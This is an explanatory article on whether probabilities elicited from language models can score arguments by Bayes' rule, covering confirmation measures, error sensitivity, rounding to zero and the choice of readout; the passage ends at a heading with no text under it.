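# Can probabilities elicited from language models be used to score arguments by Bayes' rule?

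## What is a Bayesian argument score, and what does it need from a language model?

A Bayesian argument score measures how much an argument, or a piece of evidence, should change the probability of a claim. It is named after Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in light of new information. Philosophers of science use such scores to study how observations support theories, and psychologists use them to study why some everyday arguments are better than others. In both fields, the probabilities have mostly come from people, who estimated them or made them up for examples. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give a probability for almost any statement within seconds, which makes it possible to score arguments automatically and in bulk. It is much less clear whether the model's probabilities are good enough for this use.

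### Bayes' rule on one example

Let the hypothesis H be "the drug works" and the evidence E be "a small trial reported improvement". Bayes' rule needs three numbers. One is the prior, P(H), the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the trial into account; let it be 0.3. The other two are likelihoods. P(E|H) is the probability that such a trial would report improvement if the drug works, say 0.8, and P(E|not H) is the probability that it would do so if the drug does not work, say 0.2. From these the rule yields the posterior, P(H|E), the probability that the drug works given the trial result. It is simplest in terms of odds:

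P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

The prior odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 3 to 7. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63.

The trial affects this calculation only through the likelihood ratio. A high P(E|H) alone does not support H. If most patients recover anyway, a useless drug might also "show improvement" in 80% of small trials, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, calls what the ratio measures diagnosticity. In one of her examples, "no side effects have been found in clinical trials" is no evidence of a drug's safety if nobody has run any trials, because the sentence is then equally true of safe and dangerous drugs. If researchers had instead run ten independent studies,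 each with an even chance of detecting a real side effect, a safe drug would show no side effects in all ten, and a dangerous one would do so about once in a thousand times. The same sentence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

### Three ways to turn the numbers into a score

The posterior of 0.63 is not yet a score for the trial, because it mixes what the trial contributed with what the reader believed beforehand. A confirmation measure is a formula that tries to isolate the contribution. *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000) defines three common ones side by side. On the drug example, with natural logarithms, they come to:

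- the difference measure, P(H|E) − P(H), which is 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33;
- the log ratio of posterior to prior, log[P(H|E)/P(H)], which is log 2.1 = 0.74;
- the log likelihood ratio, log[P(E|H)/P(E|not H)], which is log 4 = 1.39.

All three are positive when the evidence raises the probability of H, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it lowers it. For a single hypothesis with a fixed prior they also rank pieces of evidence in the same order. They part company when the prior varies. Here is the same trial, with the same likelihoods, for three drugs that start from different priors:

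| Prior | Posterior | Difference | Log ratio | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.39 |

The difference measure scores the trial's support for the drug that everybody already trusts above its support for the long shot. The log ratio scores its support for the long shot far higher, and the log likelihood ratio gives all three drugs the same score. Such reversals matter outside toy cases. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, Fitelson (1999) pointed out that a great many arguments in the philosophy of confirmation tacitly depend on the choice of measure.

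Philosophers have not agreed on which measure is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites defenders of the difference measure, of the log likelihood ratio, and of another measure that divides the rise in probability by the largest rise possible (0.47 for the drug). It also cites authors who think the measures capture different, complementary notions of support. The log ratio is the only measure with something like a consensus against it.

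The log likelihood ratio is practical for automatic scoring because it needs no prior, which leaves one less number to get wrong. The scores of separate items also add up, provided the items are independent once one knows whether H is true. Two independent trials like the one above score 2.77 together and bring the probability to 0.87. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, applies a closely related measure to networks of medical variables whose conditional probabilities are already specified. In one of these networks, an abnormal X-ray in a patient without tuberculosis scores 2.98 for lung cancer. The sign gives the direction of the argument and the size gives the amount of evidence. The calculation is mechanical once the probabilities are known, but an argument in a newspaper column doesn't come with them.

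### Why strength should mean change of belief

Using any of these formulas to grade arguments assumes that the point of an argument is to change belief. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) defends that view, and *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) develops it into a theory of the classic fallacies. Part of the case is that the older standards fail on easy examples. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, but it can't change anyone's belief, because a listener who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3 gives the premise 0.3 as well. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is invalid, but so is "this drug is not toxic, because the tests found no toxic effects", and people sensibly take medicines because of arguments like the second. The two arguments have the same form, so the probabilities,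 rather than the form, explain why the ghost argument is silly. A proper toxicity test would probably detect a toxic drug, whereas nobody has much confidence in our ability to detect ghosts, or much prior belief in them.

Rules of debate and diagrams of which arguments attack which don't show how strong an argument is either. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who denies that a book is in the library "because the moon is made of cheese". A diagram shows this as a counterargument like any other, and a reader has to look at its content to see that it has no force.

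People judge arguments roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Rational argument, rational inference*, 73 participants found arguments more convincing when the source was reliable, when they already leaned towards the claim, and when the evidence was a positive finding rather than the absence of one. Hahn does not base the theory on such results, because showing that an argument convinces people does not show that it should.

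If an argument's strength is how much it changes belief, a strong argument can leave its conclusion probably false. In the first row of the table, the trial multiplies the odds by four, as it does in every row, but the drug still has a 96% chance of being useless. A weak argument can likewise have a nearly certain conclusion, because the reader already had good grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Rudolf Carnap's term "firmness" for how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and "relevance" for how much the evidence changed that probability. It notes that writers in philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence have had to restate the distinction repeatedly. An automatic grader could easily confuse the two by giving high marks to every argument for a claim it already rates as probable, which would measure firmness instead of relevance.

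Some researchers do want firmness, or something near it. Pfeifer and Pankka (2017), in *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength*, call an argument strong when its premises make the conclusion highly probable and also pin that probability down precisely. Their formula takes the range of probabilities that the premises allow for the conclusion and multiplies its midpoint by one minus its width. One of their reasons for this approach is that Bayes' rule has trouble with premises that are themselves conditional, such as "if I take the train at five, I'll be home at six". In their experiment, 60 students rated four arguments, each for a different bet. In each of the two pairs of rival bets, the argument with the higher formula score also got the higher average rating, but the students' ranking of all four did not match the formula's. All the bets were on coloured balls in an urn, about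 which the students had no earlier opinion, so the experiment did not test arguments for things people already believe. The two views differ most on those arguments, and the formula would give a high score even to one that adds nothing.

### The objection that the numbers are subjective

One objection is that the drug's prior of 0.3 is subjective. Critics in informal logic, among them Walton and Ennis, add that the method demands more precision than anyone has. Hahn and Oaksford answer that dependence on the audience is a merit, because the same argument can rightly persuade one person but not another. This dependence is also limited. Readers who start at 0.01 and 0.9 can agree that the trial multiplies the odds by four, and if they disagree about that factor, they disagree about the trial itself and not just about the drug. As evidence accumulates, readers with different priors eventually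 reach the same conclusion, except for anyone who starts at exactly 0 or 1. To reduce the need for precision, one can use intervals or five coarse values, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and test whether the conclusion survives small changes in the inputs.

These replies work fairly well for a human audience, but only some of them carry over when a model supplies the numbers. Convergence doesn't help a score based on one prior and one argument. Agreement about likelihood ratios does help, but the score then depends entirely on the likelihoods. The Bayesians whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls permissive hold that the laws of probability are the only clear constraint on a rational person's beliefs, so they cannot fault anyone just for having a prior of 0.3. But someone who relies on a model's 0.3 will reasonably also want some sign that the things it rates at 30% come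 true about 30% of the time.

### From a text to a score

An automated scorer works in three steps:

1. A model reads the text and extracts the claim and the arguments or evidence that bear on it.
2. The system elicits the probabilities, which means that it gets the prior and the likelihoods out of a model by some fixed procedure.
3. Ordinary code applies Bayes' rule and a confirmation measure.

Slightly rewording the evidence during extraction can turn a moderate argument into an overwhelming one, before anyone elicits a probability. If the extracted evidence reads "a small trial reported improvement", a useless drug could easily have produced it. If it reads "the drug improved patients' health in a small trial", it nearly states the hypothesis, so P(E|not H) should be close to zero.

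Two papers on systems for analysing debates report problems with skipping the last two steps and asking the model directly how strong each argument is. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) extracted the arguments from a 327-word debate between two speakers and found that the strengths obtained by prompting were about 0.83 ± 0.05, too close together to tell good arguments from bad. *ARGORA* (2026) reports that language models favour the extreme scores 0 and 1 and otherwise tend to give grades between 0.8 and 1 regardless of quality. These findings are evidence against direct grading, but they don't yet support using Bayes' rule instead. *ARGORA*'s remedy was to have a model grade on several criteria with calibration instructions, and a model that bunches its grades may also bunch its likelihoods.

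*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the elicitation step with a working system for forecasting questions. The system first sets a prior. If the quantity has a reliable numerical history, such as a market price, it computes the prior from that history; otherwise it usually asks a model, giving it the question but no evidence. A prior that already reflected the evidence would make the formula count that evidence twice. The system then gives the model the question and one item of evidence, without the other items or a running total, and the model describes how the item bears on each possible answer. For multiple-choice questions, the model gives verbal labels of support, which a fixed scheme converts into likelihoods. Because a single answer may be noisy, the system can repeat the query, and it reduces an item's influence when the answers disagree. A formula then combines the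 prior with these assessments without calling the model again. To measure what one item contributed, the system recomputes the result without it.

Double counting can also happen between items that share a source. Suppose the second "trial" of the drug is a press report about the first. Treating the report as independent evidence would raise the probability from 0.63 to 0.87, when it should stay at 0.63. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues have the model name the source family of each item, and they keep only one item per family.

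Such a pipeline outputs a computed score. The alternative is a direct verdict, in which the model reads everything at once and states a final probability or grade. Several groups have compared the two approaches. For example, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares a forecaster that revises its beliefs in prose with a more explicitly Bayesian version that uses likelihoods from a model.

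### Calibration, coherence and stability

A computed score needs probabilities that are calibrated, coherent and stable. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so about three in ten of the drugs to which a model gives a 0.3 chance of working should work. They are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. The chances that a drug works and that it does not must add up to 1, and a model that gives a prior of 0.3 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 for the drug trial must give a posterior of 0.63. If it says 0.8 when someone asks for the posterior directly, that answer implies a likelihood ratio of 9.3, not the 4 that its likelihoods give. Probabilities are stable if the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it or asks for the answer in another format. How much an error in the probabilities distorts the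 score is a separate question.

None of these properties guarantees another. Imagine ten drugs, of which three work.

- A model gives each drug a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of failing, every time. It is coherent and stable, and badly calibrated.
- Another model always gives each drug a 0.3 chance of working. When the question is whether the drug fails, it answers 0.6 for five drugs, of which three do fail, and 0.8 for the other five, of which four fail. Every number matches the frequencies exactly and never changes, yet for each drug the two probabilities add up to 0.9 or 1.1.
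- A third model gives all ten drugs 0.3 on Monday. On Tuesday it gives 0.4 to five drugs, of which two work, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one works. It adjusts the chances of failure to match on both days. Each day's answers are calibrated and coherent, but after a trial with a likelihood ratio of 4 the posterior is 0.63 on Monday and either 0.73 or 0.50 on Tuesday.

Coherence has some bearing on accuracy. Hahn and Oaksford describe someone who gives 0.6 to "A hit B" and 0.5 to "B hit A" when exactly one of them is true. At those odds the person would pay $6 and $5 for two bets that together return $10, and so lose $1 whatever happened. Incoherence also reduces accuracy. Changing the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.41 to 0.405 if A hit B, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if B hit A. Hahn grounds the Bayesian standard in general results of this kind, but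 acknowledges that coherent beliefs can still be false, since probability theory, like logic, cannot be used to check whether the premises are correct.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) examined coherence in a typed-decision model, which answers a declared yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability and no text. It concluded that calibration and coherence "overlap but do not coincide". Calibration is averaged over many items, so it hides inconsistencies that are plain on each one, as with the second model above. Coherence checks also need no answer key, which makes them useful for arguments about unsettled questions. For comparison, the study took probabilities from an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, using two readouts. A readout is the quantity treated as the model's probability, such as a number it writes or the chance it gives to "yes" as the next word. The size and direction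 of the incoherence depended on the readout, so a test that uses only one can't separate the model's incoherence from the effect of how it was asked.

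## How accurate must the probabilities be for the score to mean anything?

A model that gives 0.2 for P(E|not H) in the drug example could just as easily have given 0.14 or 0.26. How much that matters depends on which probability is wrong and on what the score is used for.

### How an error moves each score

In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log P(E|H) − log P(E|not H)

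The last two terms are the log likelihood ratio. A small change in a number changes its logarithm by roughly the change divided by the number, so to first order, with Δ for an error,

error in the log likelihood ratio ≈ ΔP(E|H)/P(E|H) − ΔP(E|not H)/P(E|not H)

An error of 0.06 is 7.5% of 0.8 but 30% of 0.2, so the same error matters four times as much in the smaller likelihood. The smaller likelihood is P(E|not H) when the evidence supports H and P(E|H) when the evidence counts against H. If a model overstates both likelihoods by the same percentage, the errors cancel in their ratio.

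In the other two measures, likelihood errors act through the posterior. Write p for the posterior and π for the prior. The difference measure moves by p(1−p) times the error above, and the log ratio moves by (1−p) times it. An error Δπ in the prior doesn't touch the log likelihood ratio. It moves the difference by Δπ × [p(1−p)/(π(1−π)) − 1] and the log ratio by −Δπ × (p−π)/(π(1−π)). The exact results for the drug trial, with an error of 0.06 either way in one input at a time, are:

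| Input varied | Log likelihood ratio | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| P(E\|not H) from 0.14 to 0.26 | 1.74 to 1.12 | 0.41 to 0.27 | 0.86 to 0.64 |
| P(E\|H) from 0.74 to 0.86 | 1.31 to 1.46 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| P(H) from 0.24 to 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.32 to 0.33 | 0.84 to 0.65 |

The columns have different units, so a narrower range doesn't by itself make a measure safer. The difference measure also varies little in the last row partly by chance, because with a likelihood ratio of 4 it peaks at a prior of one third. Raising the prior from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles the difference, from 0.029 to 0.055.

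In the second row, the posterior lies between 0.57 and 0.71, a range many users could accept. If the trial were stricter, so that P(E|not H) was 0.05, and the error was 0.04, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 80, and the posterior anywhere from 0.79 to 0.97. The first-order formula predicts a shift of 0.8 in the log likelihood ratio in either direction. The true shifts are 0.6 down and 1.6 up, so understating a small likelihood shifts the log ratio more than overstating it by the same amount.

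Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a general version of this for belief networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. When one input about a yes/no variable changes, the log odds of any conclusion change no more than the log odds of that input. In their example, people have reportedly left a building but there is no smoke, and the network gives a 0.50 chance that someone tampered with the alarm. Either raising the prior for tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 brings that to 0.65. Both changes look negligible on a scale from 0 to 1. By their analysis, such small changes can shift a conclusion most when the input is near 0 or 1 and the conclusion is near 0.5.

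This helps explain an earlier, more reassuring result. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) added random noise to the probabilities in medical networks and found that the average probability of the true disease barely changed. Two of their explanations were that the correct posteriors were often near 0 or 1, where noise has little effect, and that symmetric errors tend to cancel in an average. Neither explanation is likely to apply when scoring a single argument about a disputed claim.

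Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the test on Hepar II, a network for liver disease. The average again changed little, but noise changed the order of the most likely diagnoses in individual patients. They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical networks. Noise had little effect when its standard deviation was below about 0.2 in base-10 log odds, which typically multiplies or divides the odds by up to 1.6. Larger noise lowered accuracy. Pushing probabilities towards the extremes did the least harm, and pulling them towards the middle did the most. Overconfidence can still distort an argument score. If the likelihoods are given as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the trial still supports the same conclusion, but the likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 9.

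### Zeros and rounding

If a model gives P(E|not H) as 0, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the posterior is 1 for any nonzero prior. No later evidence with a nonzero likelihood ratio can lower it. In a sum of log likelihood ratios, that item outweighs all the others. For the drug, the difference measure stays finite at 0.7 and the log ratio at 1.20, but only because each reaches its maximum when the posterior is 1, and both still depend on that wrong posterior.

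Rounding is a milder problem unless it produces a zero. A model that answers in multiples of 0.05 can be off by up to 0.025 through rounding alone. If P(E|H) is fixed at 0.8 and P(E|¬H) is rounded to 0.2, the true likelihood ratio is between 3.6 and 4.6, a range narrow enough that it hardly matters. If P(E|¬H) is rounded to 0.05, the ratio could be anywhere from 11 to 32. A true value of 0.02 is rounded to 0, which changes the ratio from 40 to infinity.

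Onisko and Druzdzel's *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy* measures how much of the accuracy lost to rounding comes from probabilities that become zero. When they rounded the 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II, a Bayesian network for diagnosis, to hundredths, its top diagnosis was right for 59.5% of patients. Rounding to tenths turned 400 of the probabilities into zeros, and accuracy fell to 29.5%. Replacing those zeros with tiny positive values raised accuracy to 58.2%. Accuracy was still 47.9% when they pushed every probability to nearly 0 or nearly 1.

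So a scorer should never accept a literal 0 or 1 for an uncertain event. Choosing the replacement is harder. Changing the tiny value from 0.01 to 0.0001 made little difference to the diagnoses, because a diagnosis only requires the right disease to rank first. In the drug trial, using those values as the minimum for P(E|not H) gives likelihood ratios of 80 and 8,000, so the size of the score depends mostly on which minimum was chosen.

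### Disagreement with perfect inputs

Even when the probabilities are accurate, which of two arguments is stronger can depend on how strength is measured. Suppose one argument raises the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.3 and another raises that of a different claim from 0.5 to 0.75. The first has the larger log likelihood ratio (1.35 against 1.10) but the smaller increase in probability (0.20 against 0.25).

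Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, constructed four arguments that eight measures from the literature rank in eight different ways. Here are the four arguments with the three measures used so far and the one that Crupi and his co-authors prefer, usually called Z. If the probability rises, Z is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. If it falls, Z is the fall divided by the largest possible fall, with a minus sign.

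| Argument | Prior to posterior | Difference | Log ratio | Log likelihood ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.77 | 3.14 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 1.65 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 to 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 3.04 | 0.93 |

The log likelihood ratio and Z rank the four in exactly opposite orders. On the log likelihood ratio, A ranks only just above D, and D would rank above A if D's posterior were 0.982 instead of 0.98.

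Fitelson complained that arguments in the philosophy of confirmation are incomplete when they depend on a measure of support they don't defend. For example, measures disagree about whether evidence supports a claim less once someone adds an irrelevant claim to it. When "the drug works" becomes "the drug works, and a coin tossed next door landed heads", the trial's support falls from 0.33 to 0.17 on the difference measure and from 1.39 to 0.96 on the log likelihood ratio, but stays at 0.74 on the log ratio. An automatic scorer has this problem whenever the extraction step leaves two claims joined by "and".

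The case for the log likelihood ratio that bears most directly on noisy inputs comes from Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*. He asks when the gap between two scores means anything, and answers that a small wobble in the prior or posterior must shift the score by the same amount wherever on the scale it happens. The result then depends on what counts as "the same" wobble:

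- If it is a fixed amount, such as 0.05 everywhere, the requirement leads to the difference measure.
- If it is a fixed percentage of the probability, it leads to the log ratio.
- If it is proportional to p(1−p), it leads to the log likelihood ratio.

Vassend defends scaling the error by p(1−p) because this treats H and not H alike and matches how observed frequencies vary from sample to sample. A fixed error of 0.05 is minor at a probability of 0.5 but enormous at 0.00001. He concludes that if the gaps between scores are meaningful on some measure, that measure is the log likelihood ratio. His argument is good for the way a reasonable person's beliefs vary, but rounding to multiples of 5% produces fixed-amount errors, the kind to which the log likelihood ratio is most sensitive.

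Bozza (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, also argues that the likelihood ratio is the best measure of the value of evidence in court, because it meets logical requirements that rival expressions fail. Crupi, Chater and Tentori, in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, derive likelihood ratio measures from weaker mathematical assumptions than earlier authors needed. But they do the same for measures based on the ratio of posterior to prior, so axioms alone can't decide which measure is best.

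The case for Z starts from deductive logic, where a conclusive proof should score the maximum and a refutation the minimum, whatever the prior. Z gives them 1 and −1. The difference measure fails this test because a proof of something already 90% probable scores only 0.1. The log likelihood ratio passes, with infinite scores, so the choice between it and Z depends on symmetry. A card can't be both an ace and a face card, so learning that it is one rules out the other. Crupi and his co-authors think that evidence for either should count equally against the other, even when it comes from card readers that are only 95% accurate. Z gives −0.47 in both directions, while the log likelihood ratio gives −0.78 in one and −0.69 in the other.

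In a test of the measures against people's judgments, twenty-six participants saw ten balls drawn from one of two urns and judged how much each draw supported each urn. Z's average correlations with their answers were 0.76 for one urn and 0.78 for the other. The corresponding figures were 0.74 and 0.75 for a rescaled likelihood ratio, 0.57 and 0.59 for the difference measure, and 0.49 and 0.51 for the posterior alone. The participants were evidently not just reporting the posterior. The gap between Z and the rescaled likelihood ratio was small, and for one urn it was not statistically reliable.

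The log likelihood ratio seems the better default for scoring with a model's probabilities. The symmetry argument for Z rests on a fairly delicate intuition, and Z needs a prior. Raising the drug's prior from 0.24 to 0.36 raises Z from 0.42 to 0.52.

### Direction, ranking and size

Telling whether an argument supports a claim or counts against it requires the least accuracy. It only requires knowing which likelihood is larger, and all the measures give the same answer. Ranking two arguments is harder, because errors in four likelihoods can erase the difference between their scores, and the ranking may depend on the measure. Saying how much an argument supports a claim requires the score itself to be accurate. Vassend adds, in *Confirmation and the ordinal equivalence thesis*, that anyone who treats two measures as equivalent because they rank evidence alike cannot say whether evidence substantially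 favours one hypothesis over another.

The tolerances are easy to work out for the log likelihood ratio. Suppose each likelihood may be too high or too low by a factor k. In the worst case the likelihood ratio is then off by k², and the comparison of two ratios by k⁴. For the drug trial, with its ratio of 4:

| Use | What has to hold | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The ratio stays above 1 | 2 |
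| Ranking above an argument with a ratio of 2 | The two ratios don't cross | 1.19 |
| Size | The ratio is right to within a factor of 1.25 | 1.12 |

These limits are specific to this example. If an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, both likelihoods must be accurate to within about 5% just to tell whether it supports or undermines the claim, and near-ties such as A and D require even more accuracy. Many arguments in ordinary debate probably have likelihood ratios this close to 1.

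López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show that people can agree on which explanation each observation favours and still get very different combined likelihood ratios. A researcher has twelve observations about why a democracy collapsed. Nine favour one explanation, including a "smoking gun" memo, and three favour its rival. If each ordinary observation has a ratio of 5 to 1 for the explanation it favours and the memo has a ratio of 50 to 1, the combined likelihood ratio is 156,250. A colleague who thinks 1.5 to 1 is more realistic for the ordinary observations and 2 to 1 for the memo gets about 15. Starting from even odds, both favour the same explanation, but the researcher is practically certain of it and the colleague is 94% sure.

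Their remedy is to count the pieces of evidence on each side and ignore how strong each piece is. The favoured explanation implies that more than half of all the evidence one could have found would support it, and the rival implies that at most half would. Averaging over all the proportions each explanation allows, the nine-to-three split gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. If the rival is instead assigned the proportion that fits the split best, exactly one half, the ratio falls to about 2.7. The method avoids judgments of strength, but it counts a decisive document and a piece of gossip equally unless the researcher adds a weight. Someone who trusts a model to judge which way evidence points, but not how strongly, could use the method to score a collection of independent arguments, though not to compare one argument with another.

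### Stating the tolerance of a score

The simplest way to see how errors in the probabilities affect the score is to give each input a plausible range, then calculate the score from the least favourable ends and again from the most favourable ends. If P(E|H) lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and P(E|not H) between 0.14 and 0.26, the likelihood ratio for the drug trial lies between 0.7/0.26 = 2.7 and 0.9/0.14 = 6.4. With a prior between 0.2 and 0.4, the posterior lies between 0.40 and 0.81. Checking only the ends of the prior's range can miss the extremes of the difference measure (posterior minus prior), because the prior enters it twice. Here it ranges from 0.20 to 0.43, with the maximum at a prior of 0.28.

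The calculation can also start from a chosen range for the posterior and find which changes to the inputs keep it there, as Chan and Darwiche do for a diagnosis. To keep the drug's posterior within 0.05 of 0.63, with the other inputs fixed, P(E|not H) must lie between 0.16 and 0.25. If the central value of P(E|not H) is 0.05 instead, the posterior is 0.87, and keeping it within 0.05 of that requires a value between 0.03 and 0.07. For a ranking, the limit is the largest change that leaves the order intact, which *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* calls the admissible deviation. The drug trial ranks above an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 until P(E|not H) reaches 0.4.

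Intervals show the worst case, in which every input is wrong at once, and this is often too pessimistic. A simulation can repeat the following steps several thousand times: convert each input to log odds, add random noise, convert it back and recompute the score. With the noise level that the medical networks tolerated, a likelihood of 0.2 typically lands between 0.14 and 0.28. Noise of this size almost never reverses the direction of the drug trial's support. The trial's likelihood ratio, nominally 4, falls between roughly 2 and 8 in 90% of runs. When the same noise is also applied to a rival argument with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, the trial outranks it in about nine runs out of ten.

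Asking the model the same question repeatedly measures only the random part of the noise in its answers. If the model puts P(E|not H) at 0.05 every time and the right figure is 0.2, its answers will show no variation despite being wrong. Detecting this error requires comparing the model's figure with how often such evidence occurs when the hypothesis is false.

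## Does the answer depend on how the model is asked?

In the drug example, P(E|not H) is the probability that a small trial would report improvement if the drug were useless. There are at least six ways to get a model's value for it, and they can give different numbers even for the same model and question.

### Six readouts

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, and then picking one. If the question is "Would a small trial of a useless drug report improvement? Answer yes or no", the probability of "yes" as the next token can serve as the model's answer. This takes one call and one token of output, and the number has enough decimal places that it is rarely exactly zero. It requires access to the token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also works badly once the model has reasoned in writing. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang,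 2026) found signs that an older OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, often drafted its numbers in prose and then copied them into its final answer. The tokens of a copied number have a probability close to 1 whatever the number is, so their probabilities don't indicate how uncertain the model is.

When a model is asked a yes-or-no question, some of the probability will go to openings such as "It" or "Probably" instead of "yes" or "no". One can take the raw probability of "yes", or divide it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two definitions on five small models, using multiple-choice and classification questions with letters or labels as answers in place of "yes" and "no". Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the choice of definition changed the calibration error, which is the average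 gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, it changed the error from 0.891 to 0.066. Part of the 0.149 average came from a mismatch between two scoring rules in their code, and without the mismatch the average was 0.114.

A verbalized probability is the number a model writes when asked for one, such as "20%". This method works with any model that follows instructions, and it lets the model reason first. However, models tend to write round and extreme numbers, and software has to find the number in the reply. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 0.2% of the sentences in a sentiment test. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used three other wordings, at least 80% of its replies were readable in 12 of 15 combinations of wording and dataset.

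One can also ask the same yes-or-no question many times and count the yeses. This needs no token probabilities, but each sample takes a separate call and the result is coarse. If a model outputs "yes" 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that twenty samples will contain none. The count also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the frequency is 0 or 1. Even at ordinary temperatures, a model that assigns improvement a probability of 70% may answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is the better guess.

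Another method is to ask the model for several estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how plausible it is. If the model gives 10% a weight of 0.5, 20% a weight of 0.3 and 50% a weight of 0.2, the weighted mean is 21%. Unlike a single number, the reply also shows how far apart the estimates are.

A model can be asked for qualitative labels such as "strongly supports" instead of numbers. LEAP converts these labels into likelihoods by a fixed scheme, so the model can't produce a zero unless the scheme contains one. But the size of the score then depends on the scheme. Four independent items labelled "strongly supports" multiply the odds by 625 if the label stands for a likelihood ratio of 5, but only by 81 if it stands for 3.

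A typed-decision model returns only a probability, so its reply needs no parsing. Someone still has to word the question, and there is no written reasoning to inspect when the probability looks odd.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an event

A seemingly more direct method than asking the model a question is to give it the text "The drug works" and look up the probability that the text "A small trial reported improvement" comes next. This number is easy to get because language models are trained to predict text, but it is the probability that somebody would write that sentence at that point. Bayes' rule needs P(E|H), which here is the probability that the trial would report improvement if the drug works.

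The probability a model assigns to a sentence differs from the probability of the event it describes, partly because one event has many descriptions. "The trial found that patients improved" and "The trial found that patients got better" report the same result, but each gets only a share of the probability. Longer wordings usually get less, since each additional token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1. Using the same sentence under both hypotheses cancels much of this effect in the likelihood ratio.

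Taking a ratio of text probabilities does not remove the effect of what people bother to mention. "It landed safely" is a fairly natural continuation of "The plane lost an engine", but hardly anyone would write it after "It was an ordinary flight", even though ordinary flights land safely more often than damaged planes do. A likelihood ratio computed from these two probabilities would therefore count a safe landing as evidence that the plane lost an engine, when it is evidence against it.

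Asking a question avoids most of this, because "yes" then refers to the event. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much the readouts depend on wording when the meaning stays the same. They had models answer the same factual question ten times and compared the confidence in answers with the same meaning. One readout combined the token probabilities of the whole answer, and its standard deviation among equivalent answers averaged 0.08 on one set of questions and 0.06 on another. When the models stated their confidence as a number, the averages were 0.00 and 0.02.

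### How far apart two readouts can be

Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared stated confidence with token probability on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of hard exam questions with ten options each, all five models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probability, and far above their accuracy. When the models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the gaps kept their direction in every model and shifted by less than 10 percentage points in four of the five. On easier tests, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probability, so subtracting a constant can't correct for the difference. The result in *Beyond Calibration* also depended on how the probability was read from the model.

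These models were small, with at most 7.6 billion parameters, and the numbers measured confidence in their own answers, not likelihoods. If likelihoods behave similarly, the score depends on the choice of readout. In the drug trial, a readout that adds 0.1 to both likelihoods turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.9 and 0.3, which lowers the ratio from 4 to 3. Mixing readouts would be worse, because an irrelevant fact could then count as evidence. If a system took P(E|H) from a readout that runs 0.2 higher than the one it used for P(E|not H), a fact with a likelihood of 0.5 either way would get a ratio of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, in favour of the hypothesis.

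### Likelihoods of zero

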